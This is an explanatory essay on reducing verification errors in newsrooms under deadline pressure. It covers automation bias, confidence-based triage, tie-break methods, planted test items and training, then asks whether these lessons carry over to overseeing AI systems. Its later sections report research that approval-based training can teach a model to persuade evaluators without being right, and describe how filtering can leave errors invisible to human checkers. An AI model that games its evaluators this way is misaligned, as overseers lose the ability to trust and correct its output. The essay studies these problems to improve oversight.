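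Real detectors share blind spots. All ten visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested missed the same 94 of the 600 fakes. If their errors had been independent and their average catch rate the same, all ten would have missed at most about 22 fakes in common.

Newsrooms that share an AI assistant with web search could also herd through it. If the assistant finds that several outlets have run a video and counts this in the video's favour, a newsroom that consults it is partly following those outlets without knowing it. The producer should therefore ask the assistant for the evidence behind its answer and discount any reports from other outlets.

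### Two people and one automated result

Errors can also be correlated within a newsroom, when an editor reviews a producer's decision while looking at the same detector result. In the flight simulator experiment, having a partner did not help students notice events that the automated aid failed to announce. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports that two-person crews were also as likely as people working alone to follow the aid's wrong instructions when other information contradicted them. A parallel study found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional pilots too.

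Participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each independently missed events at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The crews showed no such improvement.

The aid's silence may have reassured both students, but the experiment does not prove this because the second student was busy with another task. Still, an editor who approves the fuel depot video after seeing the same reassuring score may not have made a second check, which is a reason to keep the two judgements independent.

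### When following others is sensible

An editor could reasonably object that following a reliable agency is good judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues agree that taking others' decisions into account is "entirely rational", even for people who do not care about fitting in. Suppose an agency is right 95% of the time and a producer's quick look is right 70% of the time. The agency has passed a video as genuine, but the producer thinks it looks fake. If the video was equally likely to be genuine or fake beforehand, and the two judgements are independent, the odds that it is genuine are 19 × 3/7, or about 8 to 1, so the producer should run it.

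Stronger evidence would change the answer. If the fire service says there has been no fire at the depot, and that reply is 50 times as likely if the video is false, the odds that the video is what the agency claims become 19 to 50, a probability of about 28%. The producer should then hold it. A producer can therefore trust an agency and still check its material, but only if they are willing to act on the result.

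Newsrooms seem to distinguish between the outlets they follow. In the French data, other outlets were slowest to follow when an online-only publication broke a story. Cagé and colleagues suggest that newsrooms may have waited for more sources because these publications had weaker reputations, though the stories may also have been less interesting.

Following a news agency is justified only if the agency has its own evidence. Reuters' tariff alert carried the agency's authority but relied on CNBC, which had not found a source. A client that saw "citing CNBC" had good reason to give the alert no more weight than CNBC's original broadcast.

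Following other outlets can also benefit one newsroom at the expense of the rest. In the model, an outlet in a cascade makes its best available choice, but outlets that decide later can't tell from that choice what evidence it had. An outlet that silently holds an item also hides its evidence. In the Boston case, NBC, CBS, NPR and Reuters helped other newsrooms more by reporting that there had been no arrest than they would have by staying silent, because editors elsewhere could then see that the sources disagreed.

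## Arrangements of people and AI that reduce errors under a deadline

The producer with the fuel depot video can't fit every safeguard in before the bulletin. Each safeguard addresses a particular kind of error, and some take seconds while others take hours. A second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the detector's score would help if the producer tends to defer to that score, but it wouldn't stop an editor from wrongly assuming that someone else has approved the video. In the table, "cases only" means that real newsroom errors illustrate the problem but don't measure how well the safeguard works.

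| Remedy | What it should fix | Time on deadline | Evidence from professionals | Evidence under a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check only what the AI is unsure of | Errors of an unsure AI | About 4 minutes per item checked | No | No |
| Evidence without the AI's verdict | Over-reliance | More than with no help | No | No |
| Explanations of the verdict | Over-reliance | Reading time | No | A loose 5-minute limit |
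| Separate judgements and a tie-break | Poor use of AI advice | A second person for 22–49% of items | Doctors, in a reanalysis | No |
| Two sources | A bad source | Minutes to hours | Cases only | Cases only |
| A named approver | Unclear responsibility | Under a minute | Cases only | Cases only |
| Wording that states what is unconfirmed | Harm from an error | Seconds | Cases only | Cases only |
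| Planted test items | Missed rare fakes | A little per planted item | Airport screeners | At work, with no set limit |
| Training | Weak discrimination | None on the day | One small pilot | No |

### Sending only the uncertain items to people

A desk can save time by letting the AI decide the items it is confident about and having people check the rest, as Agarwal and colleagues also recommend. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users. Each sentence had already been labelled accurate or inaccurate by three specially trained raters, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

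The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining answers that agreed with that verdict.

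The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online raters, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the five or so raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People had to check only 15% of the sentences, and they corrected about 30 more errors than they introduced.

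The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so a desk that copied it would probably gain slightly less. The method also depends on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident, and many detectors are not. Even in this study, about 125 of the 205 remaining errors were among the sentences the AI was confident about, which nobody checks. A newsroom could reduce the danger by also having people check any item that would do serious harm if it were wrong, however confident the AI is.

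### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it had low confidence. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The results below are for individual raters on these 280 sentences.

| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
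|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who saw them did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

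The likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the AI finds a correct population figure for a city but overlooks that it dates from 1990. A rater who sees only the quotation has to interpret it and may notice the date, whereas one who also sees "accurate" and a fluent argument for it can just agree. The program accepted only word-for-word quotations from web pages, so the AI could choose misleading quotations but could not invent them.

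Showing raters only the AI's verdict did not significantly reduce their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, although the result was close to significant. Their accuracy did fall significantly when the verdict came with reasoning and evidence, or with a confidence score, probably because these additions made a wrong verdict more convincing. This happened even though the raters had read several warnings that the AI could mislead them. In a separate test, offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for being right at least 80% of the time did not reduce over-reliance either. A newsroom therefore shouldn't expect a warning label on its detector to prevent over-reliance.

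Other ways of withholding a single verdict worked less well. Raters who saw only search results, with no selected quotations, were no more accurate than those without help, and they took the longest. Raters who saw the AI argue both for and against a sentence were right 64.9% of the time. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they may have ignored its arguments because they had twice as much text to read as any other group.

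In a follow-up experiment, 264 raters saw the search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's confident verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the study's best result. Each rating took about four minutes, so five ratings of one sentence would take about 20 minutes of work, although five people could do them at once. Few news desks can spare five people, but with only one assisted rater per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8%.

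### Why the help stopped working

The raters had improved by a third round of experiments, when individuals working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. They judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones correctly, about the same as raters shown quotations in the second round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

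The raters had probably learned to find and read the evidence themselves, so they would have missed little without the AI's quotations. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were still right only 60.5% of the time, so deferring to them did more harm as the raters improved. If a rater and the AI erred independently, the rater would be right in 57% of their disagreements at 67.3% accuracy and in 65% at 74.1%. Practice may not explain the whole improvement, since weaker raters may also have dropped out.

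The 91.3% result is harder to interpret because raters from the earlier experiments could take part in the follow-up, so some had already practised. In the third round, majority votes by raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and quotations raised it only to 90.5%. Much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice. The comparison of ten groups is better evidence for showing quotations because it used separate groups of raters at the same time.

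Jain and colleagues used online workers and set no deadline. An experienced fact-checker probably resembles the practised raters more than the beginners, and might gain little from quotations about a claim that is easy to look up. Every form of help also made raters slower.

### Explanations as a remedy

Many designers hope that an AI that explains itself will be easier to overrule when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 online workers. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents they could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

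Participants who also saw an explanation of the verdict accepted 39% of the wrong verdicts, those who saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain accepted 32%, and those who saw neither accepted 36%. These differences were not statistically significant. The explanations did reduce how much people read. In the group without them, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 57% and 55% in the other two groups.

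People read less without accepting significantly more wrong verdicts, which an editor in a hurry might welcome. But the evidence was one click away, and participants could always ask for more research. Reasoning did more harm in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, where raters had to reach a verdict of their own. The safer conclusion is that explanations did not eliminate over-reliance in either study.

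The five-minute limit was a weak test of deadlines. The whole session took participants about half an hour, including the instructions and a questionnaire, so most cannot have come close to the limit on most claims. Everyone also had the same limit, so the study can't show what effect the limit had.

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants then treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A newsroom tool that shows quotations should name the source of each one, so that editors don't have to guess from such cues whether it is respectable.

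Some evidence also favours showing a verdict. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues had 99 mostly young people judge social media posts with a chatbot's help. Participants were right 82% of the time when the chatbot began by saying whether the post contained misinformation. When it only offered to help, they were right 76% of the time and sent it more messages. The study set no deadline, but a method that gives better answers with less conversation is attractive when time is short.

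The two results are compatible. A chatbot that responds only when asked does not supply selected quotations, so the comparison did not test the method that worked for Jain and colleagues. Showing a verdict also makes more sense when the AI is usually right than on the difficult sentences, where it was wrong about 40% of the time. A newsroom could show verdicts for the kinds of items a tool has usually judged correctly and only evidence for the rest.

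### Separate judgements and a tie-break

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's reduces over-reliance, but they still have to decide what to do when the two disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method that removes this decision. A person and an AI judge an item separately. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

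If everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, the method's accuracy is:

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

Here h is the accuracy of each person and m is the accuracy of the AI. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the AI and the second person are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, for a total accuracy of 82.6%. The second person has to look at 38% of the items.

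That is only slightly better than the AI alone, and less accurate people would make it worse. Under the same assumptions, the method beats an AI that is right 80% of the time only if each person is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each person must be right more than 75% of the time.

Independence matters even more. Suppose the people are still right 70% of the time on average, but are right on 75% of the items the AI gets right and only 50% of those it gets wrong. The method's accuracy then falls to 80%, the same as the AI alone, so the second person's work brings no gain in accuracy.

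Berger and colleagues compared the tie-break method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, and judging deepfake videos and news headlines. The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

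The advantage came mainly from using correct AI answers more often. People who disagreed with a correct AI changed their minds only 34% of the time when they saw its advice, whereas a second person who had not seen the advice reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. The method therefore helps with the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found, because the first person cannot overrule the AI alone.

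The method does worse when the AI is wrong, because both people then have to be right to correct the error. Two people who are each right 70% of the time would correct only 49% of the AI's errors. In the ten datasets, on items the AI got wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice and about 17 points less accurate than people with no AI at all. It still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

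A news desk's detector could easily be worse than that. The average visual detector in Yu and colleagues' test caught 28% of fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of genuine photographs. Suppose two editors each judge 70% of fakes and 70% of genuine items correctly, independently of the detector and of each other. If the detector settled their disagreements, they would catch 61% of fakes, fewer than one editor alone would, but they would wrongly flag only 14% of genuine items, compared with 30% for one editor.

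A desk that worries more about missing fakes could hold every item on which the editor and the detector disagree, instead of taking a vote. In the same example, 22% of fakes would get through instead of 39%, and the desk would not need the second editor. But it would hold or reject 38% of genuine items. That may be acceptable for clips that accuse someone of a crime, but probably not for routine pictures.

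The tie-breaker's skill also matters. In five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the weakest third scored 17 points higher than with AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but about a point lower when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were. A desk with one experienced verification editor should therefore use that person to settle disagreements rather than to take the first look at everything.

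Some of the participants were doctors, including dermatologists, but none were journalists working on a story. Berger and colleagues combined decisions that people had already made alone, so nobody used the method during the study. They also did not compare results with and without a deadline. In a newsroom, a second editor may be busy or may overhear what the first one thinks. If both editors look at the same time, the tie-break takes no longer but needs twice as many people.

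### Two sources, a named approver and honest wording

Newsrooms have older safeguards that need no AI. University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* gives advice from Matthew Wright, a computer security researcher who co-wrote a deepfake guide for journalists. Wright recommends slowing down, looking for other viewpoints of the same event and asking the person shown whether the material is genuine, all before analysing the file. For footage of a burning fuel depot, the fire service is a reasonable substitute for the person shown. The article reports no test of whether this advice reduces errors.

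A second source protects against a first that lies or makes a mistake, unless both got their information from the same place, as CNN's three sources on the Boston arrest may have. An editor can make the two-source rule more reliable with almost no extra effort by asking each source how they know. Finding a second source may take minutes or hours, and on a breaking story there may not be one yet.

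Before AP sent its false alert about missiles in Poland, editors wrongly assumed that Ron Nixon had approved the source. Requiring a named approver would have been the easiest remedy. The rule works only if the approver accepts the specific item in writing, so that colleagues don't have to infer approval from a word like "vetted". But a named approver doesn't add independent judgement if they see the same detector score and the producer's opinion first. They could look at the clip and note their view before seeing either.

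Careful wording reduces the harm from an error without making the error less likely. It takes seconds and is most useful when it separates what the newsroom knows from what it doesn't. After the strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, an editor could have reported the confirmed attack and casualties and said that the origin of the security-camera video was unclear. The audience learns much less from "unverified" alone, and coverage of the fake recording from Pikesville High School spread the allegation despite that label.

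A caveat can also discourage checking. In the earlier example of the stopping rule, half an hour of checking prevented 12 units of harm and the delay caused 10. If an editor believes that a caveat reduces the harm from an error from 100 units to 60, the same check prevents only 7.2 units, so under the rule the editor should publish now. That is sensible if the caveat does protect people, but if the audience ignores it, the check would still have prevented more harm than the delay caused.

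The AP and Bloomberg cases show what can happen when professionals on real deadlines skip or misunderstand the rules. They cannot show how many errors the rules prevent, because a newsroom has no reason to record a story that an approver stopped. Bloomberg's handbook already had a rule that staff verify releases first. A publishing system that blocks an alert until someone enters the approver's name would be harder to bypass than that rule, though a hurried editor might still enter a name without getting approval.

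### Planted test items

Airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it planted the item. A newsroom could do the same with fake videos in its verification queue. Staff would see fakes more often and learn at once when they missed one, and managers could measure how well people check items the detector has not flagged.

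There is good evidence that planted items measure how well screeners detect real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 professional screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who found more planted items also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted items had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

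Screeners found planted items more often than real ones, so the scores overstate how well they detect real threats. Some planted images also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professionals and found that a weapon was easier to spot when it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. About one image in six had such a flaw. The researchers estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted items without these flaws, instead of 11.7%, so the distortion was small. It could be larger in a newsroom that planted crude fakes from an old generator, which might also teach staff to look for the wrong signs.

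A bigger problem for newsrooms is the number of tests required. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners required about 100 planted images per person, and that decisions affecting someone's job required more than 200. If a desk planted fakes at the airport's rate of 2.9%, an editor would have to check about 3,450 items to see 100 fakes, which would take 115 shifts at 30 items a shift. A desk could get a usable figure sooner by pooling everyone's results, but that figure would measure its procedure rather than its individual editors.

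Even a pooled measure could show when people stop looking properly. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss airport security research centre, describes a study that tested working screeners with planted images. When the workload was high, detection began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on. CASRA adds that breaks can restore performance on this kind of task. A news desk could rotate people between checking and other work, although a major story makes that difficult.

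The evidence that planted items make people better at finding real ones is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to stop people missing rare targets. Making people answer more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. This looks more like a change in response bias than better discrimination. A desk might still use these bursts when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

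*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not help people detect targets better than having two people screen every image. For a newsroom with a second editor, double checking therefore looks at least as good as planting fakes, and it also catches errors in the real items. Planted fakes take less time, because each adds only one check.

Planted fakes also create risks. They must never reach air, so the system has to reveal each one as soon as the editor decides and block it from publication. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they are told it contains no planted item. Similarly, an editor who flags a suspicious clip and learns that the newsroom did not plant it still does not know whether it is genuine.

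### Training before the deadline

Training appeals to busy fact-checking desks because it takes no time on deadline day. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, gave 524 online participants short lessons in spotting AI-generated faces. Each participant judged images from one of five generators before and after the lesson. Some watched a five-minute video about signs common to many generators and answered ten practice questions. Others had a shorter lesson about the generator that made the fakes in their test.

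Accuracy rose significantly in 13 of 20 combinations of generator, lesson and type of question. The lesson about one generator mostly worked better than the general lesson. When participants judged single images and the fakes came from GPT-5, it raised accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9%, while the general lesson barely changed it (75.1% before, 75.7% after). On fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%. Participants may have learned to look for flaws that Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not produce.

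Every group had a lesson, so some of the gains could come from practice or an easier second test. Those can't explain the GPT-5 result, because both groups saw the same images and only one improved. The 342 people who returned five months later showed no significant decline in accuracy. But a newsroom rarely knows which generator to expect, and a lesson about faces doesn't help with other images, such as smoke over a fuel depot. The participants were also members of the public working without a deadline.

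Lessons about where to look for outside evidence should go out of date more slowly. Geissler and colleagues point out, though, that a check such as a reverse image search takes time and effort, and people have to repeat it for every suspect image. Training can make the search quicker, but not quick enough to fit into the last two minutes before a bulletin.

Researchers turned their "Dungeons & Deepfakes" role-play into an interactive training simulation with AI-generated scenarios, to try to teach the whole decision. A small pilot in 2025 assessed whether the simulation was practical, usable and promising as a teaching tool, and found it workable but in need of refinement. The pilot was too small to establish whether people who train this way make fewer errors in real breaking news.

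A simulation could let people practise deciding under pressure, which lessons about images cannot do. A useful trial would train half of a group of journalists, then give everyone new scenarios some weeks later, with and without a countdown. Some of the detector's verdicts would have to be wrong in each direction, because otherwise journalists could score well by learning either to obey the detector or to ignore it.

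### Fitting the checks into twenty minutes

When time is short, a desk should usually start with the checks that remove the most risk per minute. Suppose a colleague's separate look at the fuel depot video would cut the chance of error by 3 percentage points in one minute, a call to the fire service by 8 points in four minutes, and full geolocation by 10 points in 40 minutes. Geolocation removes the most risk in total, but it wouldn't finish before the bulletin and removes only a quarter of a point per minute, compared with three for the colleague's look and two for the call.

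The quicker checks can run at the same time. The producer could name the editor who will approve the video, ask someone to ring the fire service and start the detector with its score hidden. Meanwhile, the producer and the editor could each watch the clip and write down what they think. They would then open the score together and compare it with their two independent opinions. If the fire service has confirmed a fire but nobody has established where the clip came from, the bulletin can report the fire and leave out the video.

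## Whether lessons from newsrooms carry over to the oversight of AI systems

An editor who approves the fuel depot video in writing takes responsibility for it, but the approval does not show whether the editor would have noticed a fake. Oversight is effective when the person signing off would catch an error and could stop it, and is otherwise nominal. The distinction also applies to people who rate a chatbot's answers, approve the actions of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) or monitor an AI system for misbehaviour.

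Approval records are a poor way to distinguish reviewers who read AI outputs from those who approve them unread. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. One reviewer approves everything unread, while another reads everything and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Their decisions match on 985 items, so a manager who compares 30 of their decisions at random has a 64% chance of finding no difference.

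Effective oversight can also become nominal without anyone choosing that. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that newsrooms hand editorial judgement to language models gradually, through habits and workflows rather than explicit policy. The causes they identify include automation bias and AI text that imitates the organisation's own voice. An editor in such a newsroom can still reject a story and is accountable for it, but depends on the model for reasons to accept or reject it.

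### The argument from newsrooms to AI oversight

The case for applying newsroom lessons to AI oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who rate, approve or monitor AI output also face more items than they can check, and they check them with AI help.
2. People make systematic errors in those conditions.
3. The errors have the same causes in both settings.
4. Therefore, remedies that work in one setting should help in the other.

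Even if the premises are true, it is only probable that lessons from newsrooms carry over to the oversight of AI systems, because a remedy that suits a newsroom may cost too much elsewhere. A newsroom can ask a second editor to look at a doubtful video, but no company could have someone check every answer from a chatbot with millions of users.

### More items than people can check

Community Notes, a programme on X, is a good test of the workload premise because X publishes the programme's data. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

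In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate them. They warned that AI could produce more notes than people had time to rate. X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes that September. Indicator, a publication about online deception, objected that more than 85% of notes in a given month already needed more ratings, and predicted that X would eventually have to let AI rate notes as well.

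X had not done so by June 2026, when its own AI writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X showed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report these figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Ratings were still scarce, and 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten or so that a note needs before X will show it.

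The AI writer's notes received only 22% of the ratings. They received about 40% as many ratings per proposed note as other writers' notes, and about a quarter as many per note shown on X. R Street, an American think tank, found a similar difference for AI notes in general, with 304 ratings per successful correction compared with 908 for human notes. Part of the difference at X comes from a program that checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The AI may write better notes, but these figures do not measure how carefully people check the notes they approve.

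Workload is also a problem for paid raters. Each rating took about four minutes in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. At that rate, one person would need about 67 hours to rate 1,000 sentences.

The case for applying newsroom lessons to AI oversight is weaker on deadlines. Community Notes volunteers have no deadline and can skip any note, so their work is more like checking a long queue of clips than preparing a bulletin due in twenty minutes. No individual rater has to hurry, although a note reaches more readers if it appears early.

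The consequences of a reviewer shortage also depend on what happens to unchecked items. X hides a Community Note until enough people have rated it, so a shortage of raters leaves notes unpublished. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterm elections. Too few ratings may be only part of the reason, since raters may also have disagreed or nobody may have proposed a note. If an AI agent's actions go ahead unless somebody objects, a shortage of reviewers would instead let errors through.

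### Whether the errors are systematic

Random errors are fairly easy to deal with, because the mistakes of different raters tend to cancel out. Systematic errors push many raters in the same direction, so adding more raters does not remove them. The formula that X uses to score notes deals with one systematic error, political bias. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

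Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness score, while fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Suppose that μ is 0.5 and that two equally generous groups of raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If the first group rates a note 0 and the second rates it 1, a note viewpoint of 0.5 accounts for the whole difference, and the helpfulness score is 0. If both groups rate a note 0.8, the note's viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness score is 0.3. X shows notes whose helpfulness scores are high enough.

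The formula cannot remove an error that both groups make. A false note that sounds neutral and cites an official-looking source could also get 0.8 from everyone, and it would then score the same 0.3. Raters who trust the same cues tend to make the same errors, as do newsrooms that share a detector.

Raters seem to like the way AI writes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"). The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and at both political extremes. Raters' comments suggested that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

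AI notes nevertheless reached the public less often in that study (13% against 18%). X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later. The notes also collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). The AI's advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

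The study measured approval rather than accuracy. The AI notes may also have been more accurate, and good sources are a sensible reason to prefer a note. But the ratings do not indicate whether people checked those sources or were satisfied just to see them cited.

Earlier experiments give better evidence that errors are systematic. The students in the flight simulator relied too much on their aid, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants relied too much on their own judgment. The direction of the error depends on the setup, so an AI company would have to find out how its reviewers respond to its own tool before choosing a remedy, rather than assume that they defer too much.

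### Whether the errors have the same causes

The weakest premise is that verification fails for the same reasons in newsrooms and in AI oversight. One objection is that newsrooms learn from public correction. A newspaper that prints a fake may hear from readers within an hour, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's answer may never learn whether it was right.

Community Notes raters get some feedback, since they can see whether X shows a note they approved. Miller and colleagues write that contributors find it satisfying when it does. But publication shows only that other raters agreed. Someone who approved a persuasive false note would see it appear and have no reason to be more careful next time.

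Newsrooms and AI oversight both often lack feedback about errors, so the contrast between them is easy to overstate. Maier found that newspapers seldom heard about their errors, and DW reviewed its older SalamPix pictures only after a tip. Planted test items should therefore be useful in both settings, and they might work better in AI oversight, where people check more items. At the airport's rate, a rater who handles 300 short answers a day would see 100 planted errors in about 12 days, while an editor would need 115 shifts. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, which is difficult when nobody has found those mistakes yet.

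#### An AI that learns to convince its checker

A more serious objection is that a detector has no aims and gains nothing if the producer believes its score, whereas developers often train language models on people's approval, which can reward a model for being convincing as well as for being right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training can make a model better at persuading human evaluators without making it better at the task.

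Li, De and colleagues saw the same danger for Community Notes. They warned that an AI writer could learn to produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, and that better models could assemble evidence that looks solid for almost any claim.

The writer that X later built selects for notes that raters are likely to approve, and it does so at several stages. One of its two language models was specially trained on what people had found helpful. Each model writes up to three drafts, and another program picks the one that seems most likely to win approval. Other programs discard notes that seem likely to fail, and the deletion program removes more once ratings start arriving.

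Suppose that 5 of 100 draft notes contain errors that raters would notice, and another 5 contain errors they would miss. A filter that perfectly predicts raters' objections removes the first five. Of the remaining 95 notes, five are still wrong, and raters will approve them. The error rate has fallen from 10% to about 5%, but human checking can no longer reduce it. Someone who judged the system by how often raters found errors would wrongly conclude that it made none.

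X's writer has one safeguard against this. For posts with pictures or video, a program compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources cited in the note. A note that calls a picture old must cite a page containing the same picture. This tests the evidence itself, but the program is also an AI model and can make mistakes.

Newsrooms have long experience with material designed to convince them, such as the fake Vinci release and the Evin prison clip. In these cases the deception came from the source, not the checking tool. A chatbot's answer or an AI-written note is more like the fuel depot video than the detector's score, because it is the item being checked and often comes with evidence that the AI chose. The rule about using a channel that the source does not control therefore carries over well, and a rater should run a separate search as well as open the links in the note.

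Remedies that rely on the AI to help evaluate itself are riskier. Li, De and colleagues suggested that one AI could argue against a note while another argued for it, and the rater would judge. Researchers call this kind of help scalable oversight because it aims to let people supervise systems that are faster or more capable than they are. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, seeing both sides did not make raters more accurate, although a single AI wrote both arguments and had not tried to mislead anyone.

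### When a human veto makes results worse

Jain and colleagues compared their model with individual raters and found that AI is now more accurate than people at many kinds of checking. A person with a veto over the AI could therefore make results worse.

For yes-or-no judgements, the accuracy of an AI with a human veto is:

accuracy = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)e

Here, a is the accuracy of the AI alone, e is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and g is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 90.5%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 94.1%, because on 1,000 items they correct 10 errors and introduce 49.

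An arrangement that helped with last year's model could do harm with this year's, even though the reviewer has not changed. An organisation that replaces its AI tool should therefore measure e and g again, neither of which appears in a list of approvals.

One of three replies to this objection is that some errors do more harm than others. If an AI error does 20 units of harm and blocking a correct output does one, the reviewer in the second case prevents 200 units of harm and causes 49, so the veto is worth having even though it lowers accuracy. This reasoning would apply to an AI agent that could delete a customer's records, but probably not to one that suggests headlines.

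Another reply is that people can be useful if they make different errors from the AI, even if they make more of them. On Community Notes, 30% of the posts with a helpful note in June 2026 had no AI-proposed note. Li, De and colleagues expected people to do better on breaking news, where information is limited and changes quickly, and Miller and colleagues report that human notes often do well on such topics. But overseers need to keep their judgments independent of the AI's. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, seeing the AI's advice made people about five percentage points less accurate on the items the AI got wrong.

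The remaining reply is that more accurate software does not provide accountability, because someone harmed by a false accusation still needs a person or organisation that must explain the decision and can correct it. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but not to have that person review every item. Making someone answer for 1,000 decisions they had no time to examine would only give the organisation somebody to blame. An editor can instead answer for the system by testing it, deciding which items need a human check and stopping it when it fails.

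### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This category includes certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and some safety components of products. It probably does not include a newsroom's detector.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online copy, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to keep in mind that people may follow the system's output automatically or trust it too much. Article 14 calls this tendency automation bias and does not mention under-reliance.

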